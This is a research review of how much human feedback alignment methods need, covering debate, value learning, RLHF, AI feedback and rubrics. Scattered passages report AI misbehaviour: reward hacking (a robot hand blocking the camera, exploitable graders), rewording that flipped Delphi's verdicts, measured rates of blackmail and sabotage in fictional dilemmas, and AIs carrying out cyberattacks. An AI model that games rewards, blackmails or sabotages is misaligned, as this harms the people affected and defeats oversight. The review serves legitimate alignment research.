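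*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports better results on claims about COVID-19. The judges could question the debaters, who had access to relevant sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, which by the same formula reduces the labels needed from about 14 to 6. But each session took about 11 minutes. If people could judge a claim unaided in less than five minutes, collecting extra unaided labels would take less time overall, as long as the errors were random. Extra labels would not remove errors that come from shared beliefs, which are the ones debate has the best chance of correcting.

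Other evidence is less favourable. Jain and colleagues also showed raters two opposing AI arguments about each sentence, but this did not improve accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate, but that every method did worse as the overseen AI became stronger.

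### How few checks could a debate need?

The experiments with people used single claims, so they don't show how debate copes with long tasks. The case for it there is mathematical. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a long calculation made of simple steps:

1. One AI, Alice, writes down the result of every step.
2. The other, Bob, either accepts the calculation or points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs.
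3. The judge checks only that step.

With s steps, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, most of them to find the place Bob pointed to. For a million steps, the limit is about 23 bits, and doubling the number of steps adds one bit.

The proof assumes that Bob can always find the mistake. A real AI may not be able to, because Alice can construct an argument whose flaw neither of them can locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

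*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how Bob can challenge some arguments without knowing where the errors are, by choosing what to check at random. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding an error. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could reverse the result. Bob may then object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

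The same procedure can continue inside each paper. Splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims, three levels deep, gives 970,299 claims at the bottom. Each attempt gives Bob at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one and ends in one human judgment, so about 190 judgments would expose a false claim 95% of the time. In this example, an argument with a thousand times as many bottom-level claims would need only about eight times as many human judgments. The earlier design in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) covered the same class of problems but guaranteed correct results only on average over many questions.

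Li and colleagues prove that no debate method can do much better than theirs if it treats human judgment as a black box. Their method does not reduce the human judgment needed when every step has to be right, as in a mathematical proof or a program that one bug would break, because such arguments are as sensitive as possible. The method suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

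### Rewarding the appearance of success

All these methods save time by showing the rater only part of the work, and that part can be misleading. In an early OpenAI experiment, raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave it credit when it was only between the ball and the camera, so the feedback rewarded the wrong behaviour. More judgments from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake.

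Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. They assume a rater's score is a sum over features of the behaviour, each weighted by how much the rater values it.

Suppose the two features are that the hand is near the ball and that it is holding the ball. The rater believes both and gives a score of 10. A developer who knows only that the hand was near the ball would conclude that being near is worth 10, and would train the robot to hover. If the developer also knows what the rater believed, they learn that the two features together are worth 10. If the rater then sees a clearer video in which the hand is near the ball but empty, and scores it 0, the developer can work out that being near the ball is worth nothing and holding it is worth 10.

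The second video is essential because no number of judgments can separate the two values if a nearby hand always looks as if it is holding the ball. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs, across everything they observe, cover every possible combination of features.

The repair works in theory, but a developer would need to know which features a rater thinks in terms of and what the rater believes about each one. Lang and Forré consider modelling raters this exactly unrealistic. They suggest using a large AI model's internal representations to build a looser model that includes the rater's actual beliefs as one possibility, but they have not tested this. Their theory also assumes exact numerical scores for every observation, which raters don't provide.

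### Judging only the easy tasks

Developers could instead collect judgments only on tasks that people can judge well, and rely on the AI to generalise to harder ones. In 2023, Burns and colleagues studied a related question, weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and tested whether the strong models could outperform the weaker ones. They measured the performance gap recovered, which is the share of the distance between a weak baseline and the best achievable result that the strong model covers. If the baseline scores 60, the best result is 80 and the strong model reaches 75, it has recovered 75% of the gap.

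Later results suggest that generalisation from easy tasks to hard ones depends heavily on which easy tasks developers choose. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training on easy questions gave limited gains on hard ones, and that the gains shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), models learned to solve hard problems without training on any that were equally hard, as long as the training included simple ones. Models trained on only the very simplest problems did not learn to solve the hard ones.

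Easy tasks can also teach shortcuts. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried to train a model to find paths in a network with ten branches, each ten points long. When the training included easy networks with only two branches, the model often explored two branches and stopped, even on the hard networks.

All these problems had checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about whether judgments of simple advice would teach an AI to give good advice on a year-long plan. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) doubts that training would carry over in this way to research tasks that no program can check, arguing that AI's current skill at such tasks comes mostly from training on similar ones with human or AI feedback. A developer would also need some reliable judgments of hard tasks to check whether the training had carried over.

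One compromise is to collect a few detailed expert judgments on the hard task and train an AI to imitate them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in alignment research, with the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 standing in for the human expert. A grader that learned from the expert's full written assessments closed the whole performance gap with a tenth as many expert judgments. Graders that learned only from the expert's scores were much easier to exploit. The saving could be smaller with human experts, since people take longer to write an assessment than to give a score.

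### Which methods change how cost grows?

| Method | How human time grows with task length |
|---|---|
| Critiques, if people still review the whole run | In proportion, but at a lower rate |
| Splitting the task and checking every part | In proportion |
| Splitting the task and judging a sample of parts | Roughly constant per judgment |
| Debate | Much more slowly than the task, in theory |
| Judging only easy tasks | Not at all, if the AI generalises |

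If human review time grew tenfold a year, along with the length of tasks that AI can do, reducing it by a fixed percentage would not help for long. A 75% cut would offset about seven months of growth, and a 90% cut would offset one year.

Judging a sample of parts could save far more. If each part took 1.8 hours to review, 100,000 comparisons on 400-hour tasks would cost $16 million instead of $970 million, and the cost per comparison wouldn't rise for longer tasks. Longer tasks may contain more kinds of parts and so need more judgments, but the total cost would still grow much more slowly.

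Summarizing a novel is unusually easy to split into smaller tasks, because a summary of summaries is still a summary. Wu and colleagues left open how many other tasks can be divided this way. Some of what people value may depend on the whole and not on any single part. For example, every email in a negotiation can be polite and accurate while someone is still treated unfairly in the negotiation overall.

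## How much more does ambitious value learning ask for than teaching tasks?

No one has measured how much human feedback ambitious value learning would take. Rough estimates range from under two thousand judgments to trillions, depending on how much an AI already understands about people and how often it is allowed to be wrong. Some mistakes about human values would remain no matter how much data of the usual kinds it received, because the data are equally consistent with the mistake and the truth.

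### What ambition adds

A narrow value learner that schedules appointments has to find out what its user is trying to do. At the other extreme, *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes an AI that, if humanity disappeared tomorrow, could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. Such an AI would have to act in situations unlike any that people have judged. It would have to answer questions of population ethics, such as whether a larger population is better than a happier one, and decide which creatures matter and how to use technologies nobody has foreseen.

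On many of these questions, people have no settled view for an AI to learn. Christiano points out that people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and he doubts that a person always wants a single thing. A narrow value learner can still work despite this, because it only has to do as well as a person would and make changes that people would reliably recognise as improvements.

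People also disagree with each other and change over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that several earlier methods for inferring preferences assume that a person's behaviour follows a fixed rule. Such a method would treat an opinion someone gave up years ago as evidence of what they want now. Ambitious value learning also has to produce a reward function that is safe to optimise without limit, and small errors in a reward function do the most damage under that kind of optimisation.

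The number of situations that matter grows with the AI's abilities. A program that picks the next song only needs information about its user's taste in music, but an AI that can do almost anything needs information about what people think of almost everything. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. For example, a person who has never met a scorpion has never shown, by running away from one, that they don't want it in their bedroom.

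### Ranking outcomes from scratch

Suppose an AI knows nothing about people and has to learn how they would rank N outcomes. There are N! possible rankings (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), and one comparison can at best rule out half of the remaining rankings. Learning the complete ranking therefore takes at least log₂(N!) comparisons, which is about 8,500 for a thousand outcomes and 18 million for a million.

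Real raters make errors, but the number of comparisons they need seems to grow at a similar rate. In *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) calculated Elo ratings from comparisons of randomly chosen pairs of items. The number of comparisons needed to classify N items at a constant accuracy grew as N log N.

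Eighteen million comparisons is only about thirteen times as many as Meta collected for Llama 2, but a million outcomes is very few. Describing each outcome by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether anyone was lied to and whether the work was finished on time, gives over a billion possible outcomes. The table shows how much information it takes to rank them all under different assumptions about how regular human values are, counting ten bits for each number the AI has to learn.

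| What determines the value of an outcome | Numbers to learn | Information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact separately | 30 | 300 |
| Single facts and pairs of facts | 465 | 4,650 |
| Single facts, pairs and groups of three | 4,525 | 45,250 |
| No regularity at all | One position for each outcome | 31 billion |

Pairs matter because a lie about a surprise party is less serious than a lie about a medical test. If human values resemble any of the first three rows, people could supply enough information, provided the AI generalises correctly, but no amount would be enough if they resemble the last row. The debate over how much feedback is needed is largely about how regular human values are and how much of that regularity an AI already knows.

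### Pointing to a concept the AI already has

Optimists think a capable model has already learned most of what it needs. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people learn without supervision, though its author expects many of the details to be wrong. If this is right, a model trained on human writing could learn many of the same concepts. *alignment is proven tractable* argues that much of the older thinking about AI risk assumed nobody could convey their values to a computer, and that language models have made this problem tractable but have not solved it.

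A short calculation shows how little feedback this could take. Suppose a model contains a million candidate ideas of what people want, one of which is exactly right. Raters compare random pairs of outcomes and make no mistakes. A candidate that gets a share ε of all pairs wrong has a chance of 1 − ε of agreeing with the raters on any one pair. Its chance of agreeing with them on n pairs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). With a million candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most a million times as large. To bring it down to 5%, the number of comparisons has to be

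n = ln(1,000,000 / 0.05) / ε

With a million candidates, 1,681 comparisons are enough if the AI can be wrong about 1% of pairs. With a trillion candidates, it would need only 3,063. The acceptable error rate matters far more. Still with a million candidates, the AI needs 17 million comparisons if it can be wrong about only one pair in a million. An ambitious value learner would need an error rate closer to one in a million.

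The calculation also applies only to pairs like the ones raters saw. "What people want" and "what people would approve of after reading the AI's report" give the same ranking whenever the report is accurate. If every training pair comes with an accurate report, the comparisons can't distinguish the two, however many the developer collects.

### How much information do values contain?

The opposing view is that human values are full of detail, and that each new area of life adds more. Roger Dearnaley tried to estimate how much in *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Dearnaley argues that, with unlimited computing power, the genomes of humans and some crops would be enough to simulate people and study what they value, which puts the upper limit at roughly ten gigabytes.

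No real AI could run that simulation, so it would need the information in a usable form. Dearnaley based the low estimate on zookeepers, who can keep an animal species alive with the contents of perhaps twenty thick books on zookeeping and veterinary medicine, or about 100 megabytes. The high estimate is a hundred thick books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, sociology and ecology, which would take up to a terabyte with illustrations.

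If people had to supply all of this through comparisons, it would take between 800 million and 8 trillion comparisons at one bit each. But nearly all of it already exists in books, and Dearnaley treats books and language models as free because people produce them for other reasons. Only a list of trustworthy sources, and a way to translate them into terms the AI can use, might need special research. People would then need to supply only the information missing for an AI that already has the internet, which is much less.

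The estimate covers only a starting point good enough for the AI to go on learning safely. Dearnaley suspects that a finished model of human values would be vast. People also disagree about whether the starting point has to be perfect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, has compared human values to a phone number, since getting 90% of the digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% like your friend. Dearnaley thinks values are more like parenting, where bad parents may get 90% right, good parents get 99%, and perfect parents get 99.99%.

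Some errors would still be fatal, as with a doctor who knows almost an entire medical textbook but believes that strychnine cures colds. A developer who accepts Dearnaley's view should therefore check the few essentials repeatedly, and can tolerate more errors in the rest. Tolerating those errors also depends on the AI being cautious and continuing to correct its understanding of human values before it makes large changes to people's lives.

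### Ten dimensions or a thousand

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gets a much larger number from a formula by Abbeel and Ng for learning from an expert's demonstrations:

m = 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of features the expert cares about, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the chance of failure. The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the expert looks, which is about 100 steps when γ is 0.99. With that γ, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, a thousand features take about 21 billion demonstrations and ten features take about 120 million. The post concludes that people can teach an AI their values only if those values depend on a small number of dimensions.

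The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, and far fewer might do. Both numbers also fall by a factor of 100 if the horizon is 10 steps instead of 100. The post's author is confident only in the direction of the result and suggests a test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of people's choices should level off after about 150 comparisons. The flat curve for subjective preferences in the *WorldPM* study doesn't settle this, because its training and test votes came from different groups of people.

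One reader cited experiments on language models as evidence that human values have few dimensions. Training a model to write bad code can also make it give false medical advice and praise Hitler, and often a single direction in the model's internal activity controls all of this behavior. Another reader replied that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the model already contains a detailed idea of what the direction refers to. This reply counts against the claim that values are simple, but it supports the claim that pointing to them takes little information.

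### Working out values from other values

De Font-Reaulx thinks AI researchers have overestimated how irregular values are. People can predict that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because they know that the stranger wants to stay healthy and that scorpions sting. Many values are instrumental in this way, meaning that a person holds them because of their effect on something else the person values. De Font-Reaulx gives a formula:

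value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other outcomes

Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and not having it a value of 0. She believes a vaccine would cut her risk of flu from 10% to 4%. Her expected value is −10 without the vaccine and −4 with it, so the vaccine is worth +6 to her. If she gives the needle a value of −1, the total is +5. An AI that knows these few facts can predict her choice without asking her about vaccines, and can do the same for masks, crowded trains and a flu drug that doesn't exist yet.

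If most values work like this, the number of judgments needed depends much more on how many basic values people have than on how many outcomes are possible. De Font-Reaulx does not estimate the number of basic values. Using the method also requires knowing what Miriam believes, and behaviour leaves that ambiguous too, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows for predictions about new situations.

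The approach works best where the answer is already fairly obvious. Almost anyone would object to an unprecedented catastrophe, because it would destroy things they care about. Population ethics is harder because people's basic values seem to conflict. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do when a value rests on a false belief, as with a smoker who would quit if they knew the risks.

### Rational, perverse or indifferent

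All of these estimates assume that enough data about people would reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't reveal them. They describe a person by a reward function, which is what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions.

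Suppose Ann always orders cake instead of fruit. At least three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly:

| Ann's planner | Ann's reward for cake | Ann's reward for fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses whatever she values most | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses whatever she values least | −1 | 0 |
| Orders cake no matter what she values | 0 | 0 |

Watching another thousand lunches would not help, because all three explanations predict cake every time. Asking Ann would not help either, because her answer is also behaviour. If she always acts against her values, she may also say the opposite of what she wants. Any reward function can be made to fit any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour.

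Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, does not help here. Any planner and reward together determine the behaviour, so describing them takes at least about as much information as describing the behaviour. The third explanation in the table takes hardly any more, since it is just the behaviour plus a reward of zero. The second is the first with two minus signs added, so it is almost as simple as the first.

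The explanation that people would call reasonable is probably longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation of their bids has to specify how much of each bid was bias. Behaviour alone doesn't provide that information, and people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently.

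Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by imagining an AI with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible experience. Even with this table, inferring what the person wants is still an unsolved problem. The table is enough if the AI only has to match a human expert, because it can copy the expert's behaviour. To do better than the expert, it has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Ambitious value learning is therefore much harder than teaching a task that people already do well.

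### Adding an assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that an AI with a few of them could infer the rest from enough data.

RLHF already relies on such an assumption. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters tend to choose the better output and make only random errors, which rules out the perverse Ann. Christiano thinks simple assumptions like this are good enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

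Rohin Shah lists several better assumptions in *Future directions for ambitious value learning*. Researchers can specify a bias, such as discounting the future too steeply, and infer values given that bias. They can also let the AI learn the biases, starting from the assumption that people are nearly rational. An AI could treat regret as a sign of a mistake, or expect what people say to match roughly what they do. Researchers could also look at how the brain makes decisions, not only at the decisions themselves.

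Shah thinks that keeping the AI uncertain about people's values doesn't avoid the problem. Once the AI has all the evidence it will ever get, it will maximise the average of the reward functions that still fit that evidence, and that average is itself a single reward function that could be wrong.

In the discussion of Shah's post, one reader suggested that people understand each other because they have similar brains and can use their own minds to simulate someone else's. A language model doesn't have a human brain, but it was trained on many human judgments of other people's motives and mistakes, so it may have learned many of the same assumptions. Someone would still have to decide that the AI should act on those assumptions, which takes very little data. For example, one bit is enough to choose between a reward function and its exact opposite, but the AI can't get that bit from watching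 Ann eat lunch, however long it watches.

### Rewards that infinite data cannot tell apart

A different kind of ambiguity remains even when the AI knows exactly how people make decisions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions each kind of data can't distinguish, even with infinite data. They then asked whether this ambiguity matters for how the developer will use the reward function.

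Take a household robot that learns from watching its owner use a dishwasher that breaks one glass in ten. Suppose the owner's behaviour reveals only the average value of putting a glass in the machine. Two very different reward functions can give the same average:

| Reward function | Clean glass | Broken glass | Average if 10% break | Average if 50% break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 1 | −5 | 0.4 | −2 |
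| A wrong one | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |

In the owner's kitchen the error is harmless, because both functions lead to the same action. But in a house where the dishwasher breaks half the glasses, a robot with the wrong function would keep loading it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the data determine only such averages, the learned reward for any action whose consequences have changed could be anything.

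No amount of data from the first kitchen would fix the problem, but adding data from the second would. The two averages, 0.4 and −2, give two equations for the two unknown rewards, and only 1 and −5 satisfy both. Data from a new setting can therefore help more than extra data from the same one, but the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe can persist no matter how many settings an AI observes.

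Comparisons do better in theory. If raters compare short pieces of behaviour and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, infinite data determine the reward of everything that can happen in the training environment. Perfect raters would teach the AI less, because it can infer the size of the gap between two rewards only from the raters' errors. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact pattern of errors, and real raters are unlikely to follow the formula exactly.

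Even ideal comparisons provide no information about events that are impossible in the training environment. This rarely matters for a narrow task, but an ambitious value learner would have to judge new technologies that make such events possible, and its judgments of them would depend on how it generalises.

### Learning from people who disagree

So far the argument has treated humanity as one person. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) reviewed 95 articles on training language models with human feedback in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, and found that developers often assume preferences are stable, universal and objective. Nearly all the recent projects they examined took their feedback from crowdworkers, and at least 13 relied on their own researchers for part of the work.

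In Narimanzadeh and colleagues' simple model of why raters disagree, each rater adds up the features of an item, such as the amount of swearing in a comment, with weights that differ from person to person. Some of these weights reflect prejudices that many raters share. For example, crowdworkers tend to rate comments as more toxic when they mention race or LGBTQ topics.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) attempted to record these differences. It recruited 1,500 people in 75 countries, focused on controversial and value-laden topics, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), each participant first wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. They then talked to several chatbots, rating up to four answers to their opening message and two at each later turn.

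The dataset includes two samples of 300 people, one matched to the population of Britain and the other to that of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity. A sample of 300 is enough to estimate the share of a country that holds an opinion to within about 6 percentage points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the sample, the margin is about 18 points. To measure that group's views as precisely as the whole country's, researchers would need 300 of its members. The number of judgments needed therefore grows with the number of groups whose views developers want to know, but hardly depends on the size of each group.

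Learning what each individual wants takes even more feedback, unless people have something in common. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats a person's preferences as a combination of features that the AI learns from many people. For a new person, the AI then only has to learn how much weight they give each feature. If there are ten features and most pairs of answers are close in value to the person, about 160 comparisons would be enough to estimate the gap between two answers to within 0.5 on the Bradley–Terry scale. For an even choice, the predicted probability would then be within about 12 percentage points of the true 50%.

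A PRISM conversation lasts 3.4 turns on average and yields about eight comparisons, so 160 comparisons would take about 19 conversations. A hundred features would take about 190 conversations. These estimates hold only if the features already cover what the new person cares about. If the features come from a narrow group's judgments, more comparisons from someone outside the group can't add a missing feature.

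### Millions of moral judgments

The Moral Machine website collected moral judgments by asking visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad and colleagues reported in 2018 that it had gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People broadly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, but the strength of these preferences varied by region.

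All 40 million decisions were about the same kind of crash, with only nine factors varied, such as age and the number of people. The project measured a few preferences very precisely but collected no data on when people think it is acceptable to break a promise.

Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues trained on about 1.7 million human judgments of ordinary situations, covered far more of everyday life. People agreed with about 92% of its verdicts on new situations. But users soon found that rewording a question could reverse the verdict. Adding "if it makes everybody happy" changed the verdict on genocide to approval. An 8% error rate on ordinary questions would be respectable for a narrow system. But people who searched for Delphi's errors found extreme ones within days, and a strong optimiser would be better at searching.

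### Getting by with narrow values

Christiano defends the narrow approach by arguing that an AI may not need to know what people ultimately want. It could learn goals that serve almost any set of values, such as keeping people in control of their AI systems, gaining resources for them and helping them understand what they want. A very capable AI could use all its abilities to pursue these goals and leave the hard questions about values for people to answer later.

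The AI could also learn how people want to think through such questions. It would help them avoid errors they would recognise as errors, and give them time, advisers and better tools. Judging whether an argument contains an error is a much narrower task than judging whether its conclusion is right.

This changes what feedback developers would need. Under the ambitious approach, people's judgments would have to cover every situation before the AI acts on its own. In Christiano's version, the AI keeps asking its users as circumstances change, so people have to give feedback for as long as they use the AI, but nobody has to answer questions about a future they can't yet imagine.

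The approach still depends on concepts that are hard to teach. An AI has to know what counts as meaningful human control, including when people only appear to be in charge. A commenter on Shah's post added that an AI would have to protect its user from manipulation by other people's AIs. It would need to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, and the commenter doubted that this is much easier than learning to do philosophy.

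## How much human judgment can AI feedback replace?

AI feedback can replace most of the individual human judgments that go into training a chatbot. In a 2023 experiment, people liked an AI trained on AI-labelled comparisons about as much as one trained on human-labelled comparisons. AI feedback replaces less of the work of checking results. When an AI judge is no more accurate than the AI it evaluates, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

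### A list of principles instead of labels

Anthropic introduced the best-known method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests without having human raters compare large numbers of harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and had an AI apply it in two stages.

The first stage produces better answers to imitate:

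1. A chatbot trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers show it one of the principles and have it criticise its own answer.
3. The chatbot rewrites the answer to fix the problems it found.
4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.

The second stage is RLHF with an AI as the rater. The new chatbot writes two answers to each request, and another model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a given principle. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label. If it gives A 80%, the reward model is trained to predict 80% too. A human rater would have to repeat the judgment many times, or many raters would have to vote, to convey that much about a close call.

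AI feedback can replace human judgment only if the AI judge's confidence is reasonable. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason in writing before choosing, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, so they had to limit its probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. Crowdworkers who talked to the finished chatbot found it less harmful and less likely to avoid difficult questions than one trained on human labels for harm. The principles therefore replaced human labels for harm, but people still judged helpfulness and tested the result.

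### AI labels against human labels

In *RLAIF* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, Lee and colleagues at Google trained one model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and an identical one on comparisons by a larger language model. Human evaluators preferred the model trained on human feedback to a baseline trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time, and preferred the model trained on AI feedback to the same baseline 71% of the time. When they compared the two models directly, they preferred each half the time. In a test of harmlessness, the evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after AI feedback and 76% after human feedback.

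The gains might have come only from using a larger, more capable model as the judge, so Lee and colleagues also tested a judge no larger than the model being trained. Evaluators still preferred the trained model's output to the baseline's 68% of the time.

The judge agreed with human raters on up to 78% of the summary pairs, at least as often as raters in the earlier summarisation work agreed with one another. It tended to favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports a price of about $4,000 for 100,000 judgments by GPT-4, or 4 cents each. At $20 an hour, 4 cents would pay for about seven seconds of a human rater's time.

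These results made AI judges common. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, developers now use them to compare models, train reward models and filter AI-written training data. But both experiments covered short answers that a person could read in a minute or two, so people could easily tell whether the method had worked. The experiments provide little evidence about tasks that people find hard to judge.

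### Human labels that guide AI labels

Developers can also use a small set of human labels to improve a large set of AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected 40 million pairs of answers this way and trained its reward models on 26 million of them. People first labelled a small set carefully, checking facts with search engines and other tools. A language model then labelled a much larger set, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples for each new pair.

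The researchers trained a reward model on the results, checked which human-labelled pairs it got wrong, and used those mistakes to choose what to label next. In a second stage, reward models sorted millions more pairs without human help, keeping labels that looked consistent and sending doubtful ones back to a language model.

Each human label served as an example for the AI judge and as a test of the reward model, so it influenced many pairs besides its own. Careful selection also mattered more than volume. An early 8-billion-parameter version trained on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the collection at that point, outperformed the best existing 70-billion-parameter models. The finished models led seven benchmarks for reward models, but the training runs in *RewardBench 2* showed that such scores can be a poor guide to how well an AI trained with a reward model will perform.

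### Criteria that people write once

AI judges can also grade answers using rubrics that experts write. A doctor's rubric might add five points for asking about chest pain, add three for recommending urgent care, and subtract four for suggesting a dangerous drug. An answer that asks about chest pain but recommends nothing would score five out of eight.

A rubric can save human time because it is reusable. If writing one takes an hour and comparing two answers takes ten minutes, the rubric saves time once training needs more than six comparisons on that question. Reinforcement learning may use hundreds of attempts at the same question. In *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, Singh (2026) argues that rubrics are hard to get from people but scale better than methods that infer the same criteria from comparisons. Singh also argues that an AI judge that follows a rubric still needs testing to show that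 it reproduces human preferences.

A rubric also covers only what its writer thought of. If the doctor forgot to penalise needless alarm, an AI could learn to send every patient to hospital and still get a full score. A rater comparing two whole answers might have noticed the needless alarm.

For complicated work, a rubric may not remove the need for human graders. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AIs on tasks the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They held the AIs to the standards they expect of human work, and the leading models met about two-thirds of the rubric. Evaluating these tasks took more work than most standard benchmarks require.

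### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

The most ambitious use of written principles is to change how an AI behaves in situations that no rater has judged. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of AI-written data and measured how often it took the unethical option.

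| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

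In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, so this dataset resembled the test least. Training on it still matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text. The advice data also did better than the other datasets on a broader automated check for misbehaviour, whereas training on dilemmas similar to the test had not reduced misbehaviour in separate audits.

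Claude did most of the writing. The process started with a section of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and behaviour it wants. Claude invented a user with a related problem, improved the question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Without that rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

Human comparisons transferred poorly to the same setting. When the researchers used the reward model from their RLHF training to select good transcripts, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this reward model was a bad guide to how an AI should behave in such situations. Most of the earlier training against harmful behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the test the AI acted on its own with software tools. More comparisons of chats might therefore not have improved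 the results.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on AI-written documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In related tests, improvements of this kind lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The results support the idea from the previous section that an AI can learn a great deal from being pointed to concepts it already has. But the tests covered a limited set of situations and mostly used smaller, older models. The training's effect also depended partly on the AI being called Claude, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI another name.

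Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AIs had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems.

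The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that most of their first attempts generalised badly. They identified some kinds of data that generalised better, but they don't fully understand why. A developer therefore cannot tell in advance whether a page of principles will work in a new setting. If the principles often fail, people have to check the AI's behaviour in each one, and the human judgment needed grows with the number of things the AI does.

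### AI judges on long computer tasks

AI judges could save the most human time on long tasks. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as judges of computer work on Windows, macOS and Linux. Each judge read an instruction and a record of screenshots and actions, then decided whether the work satisfied the instruction.

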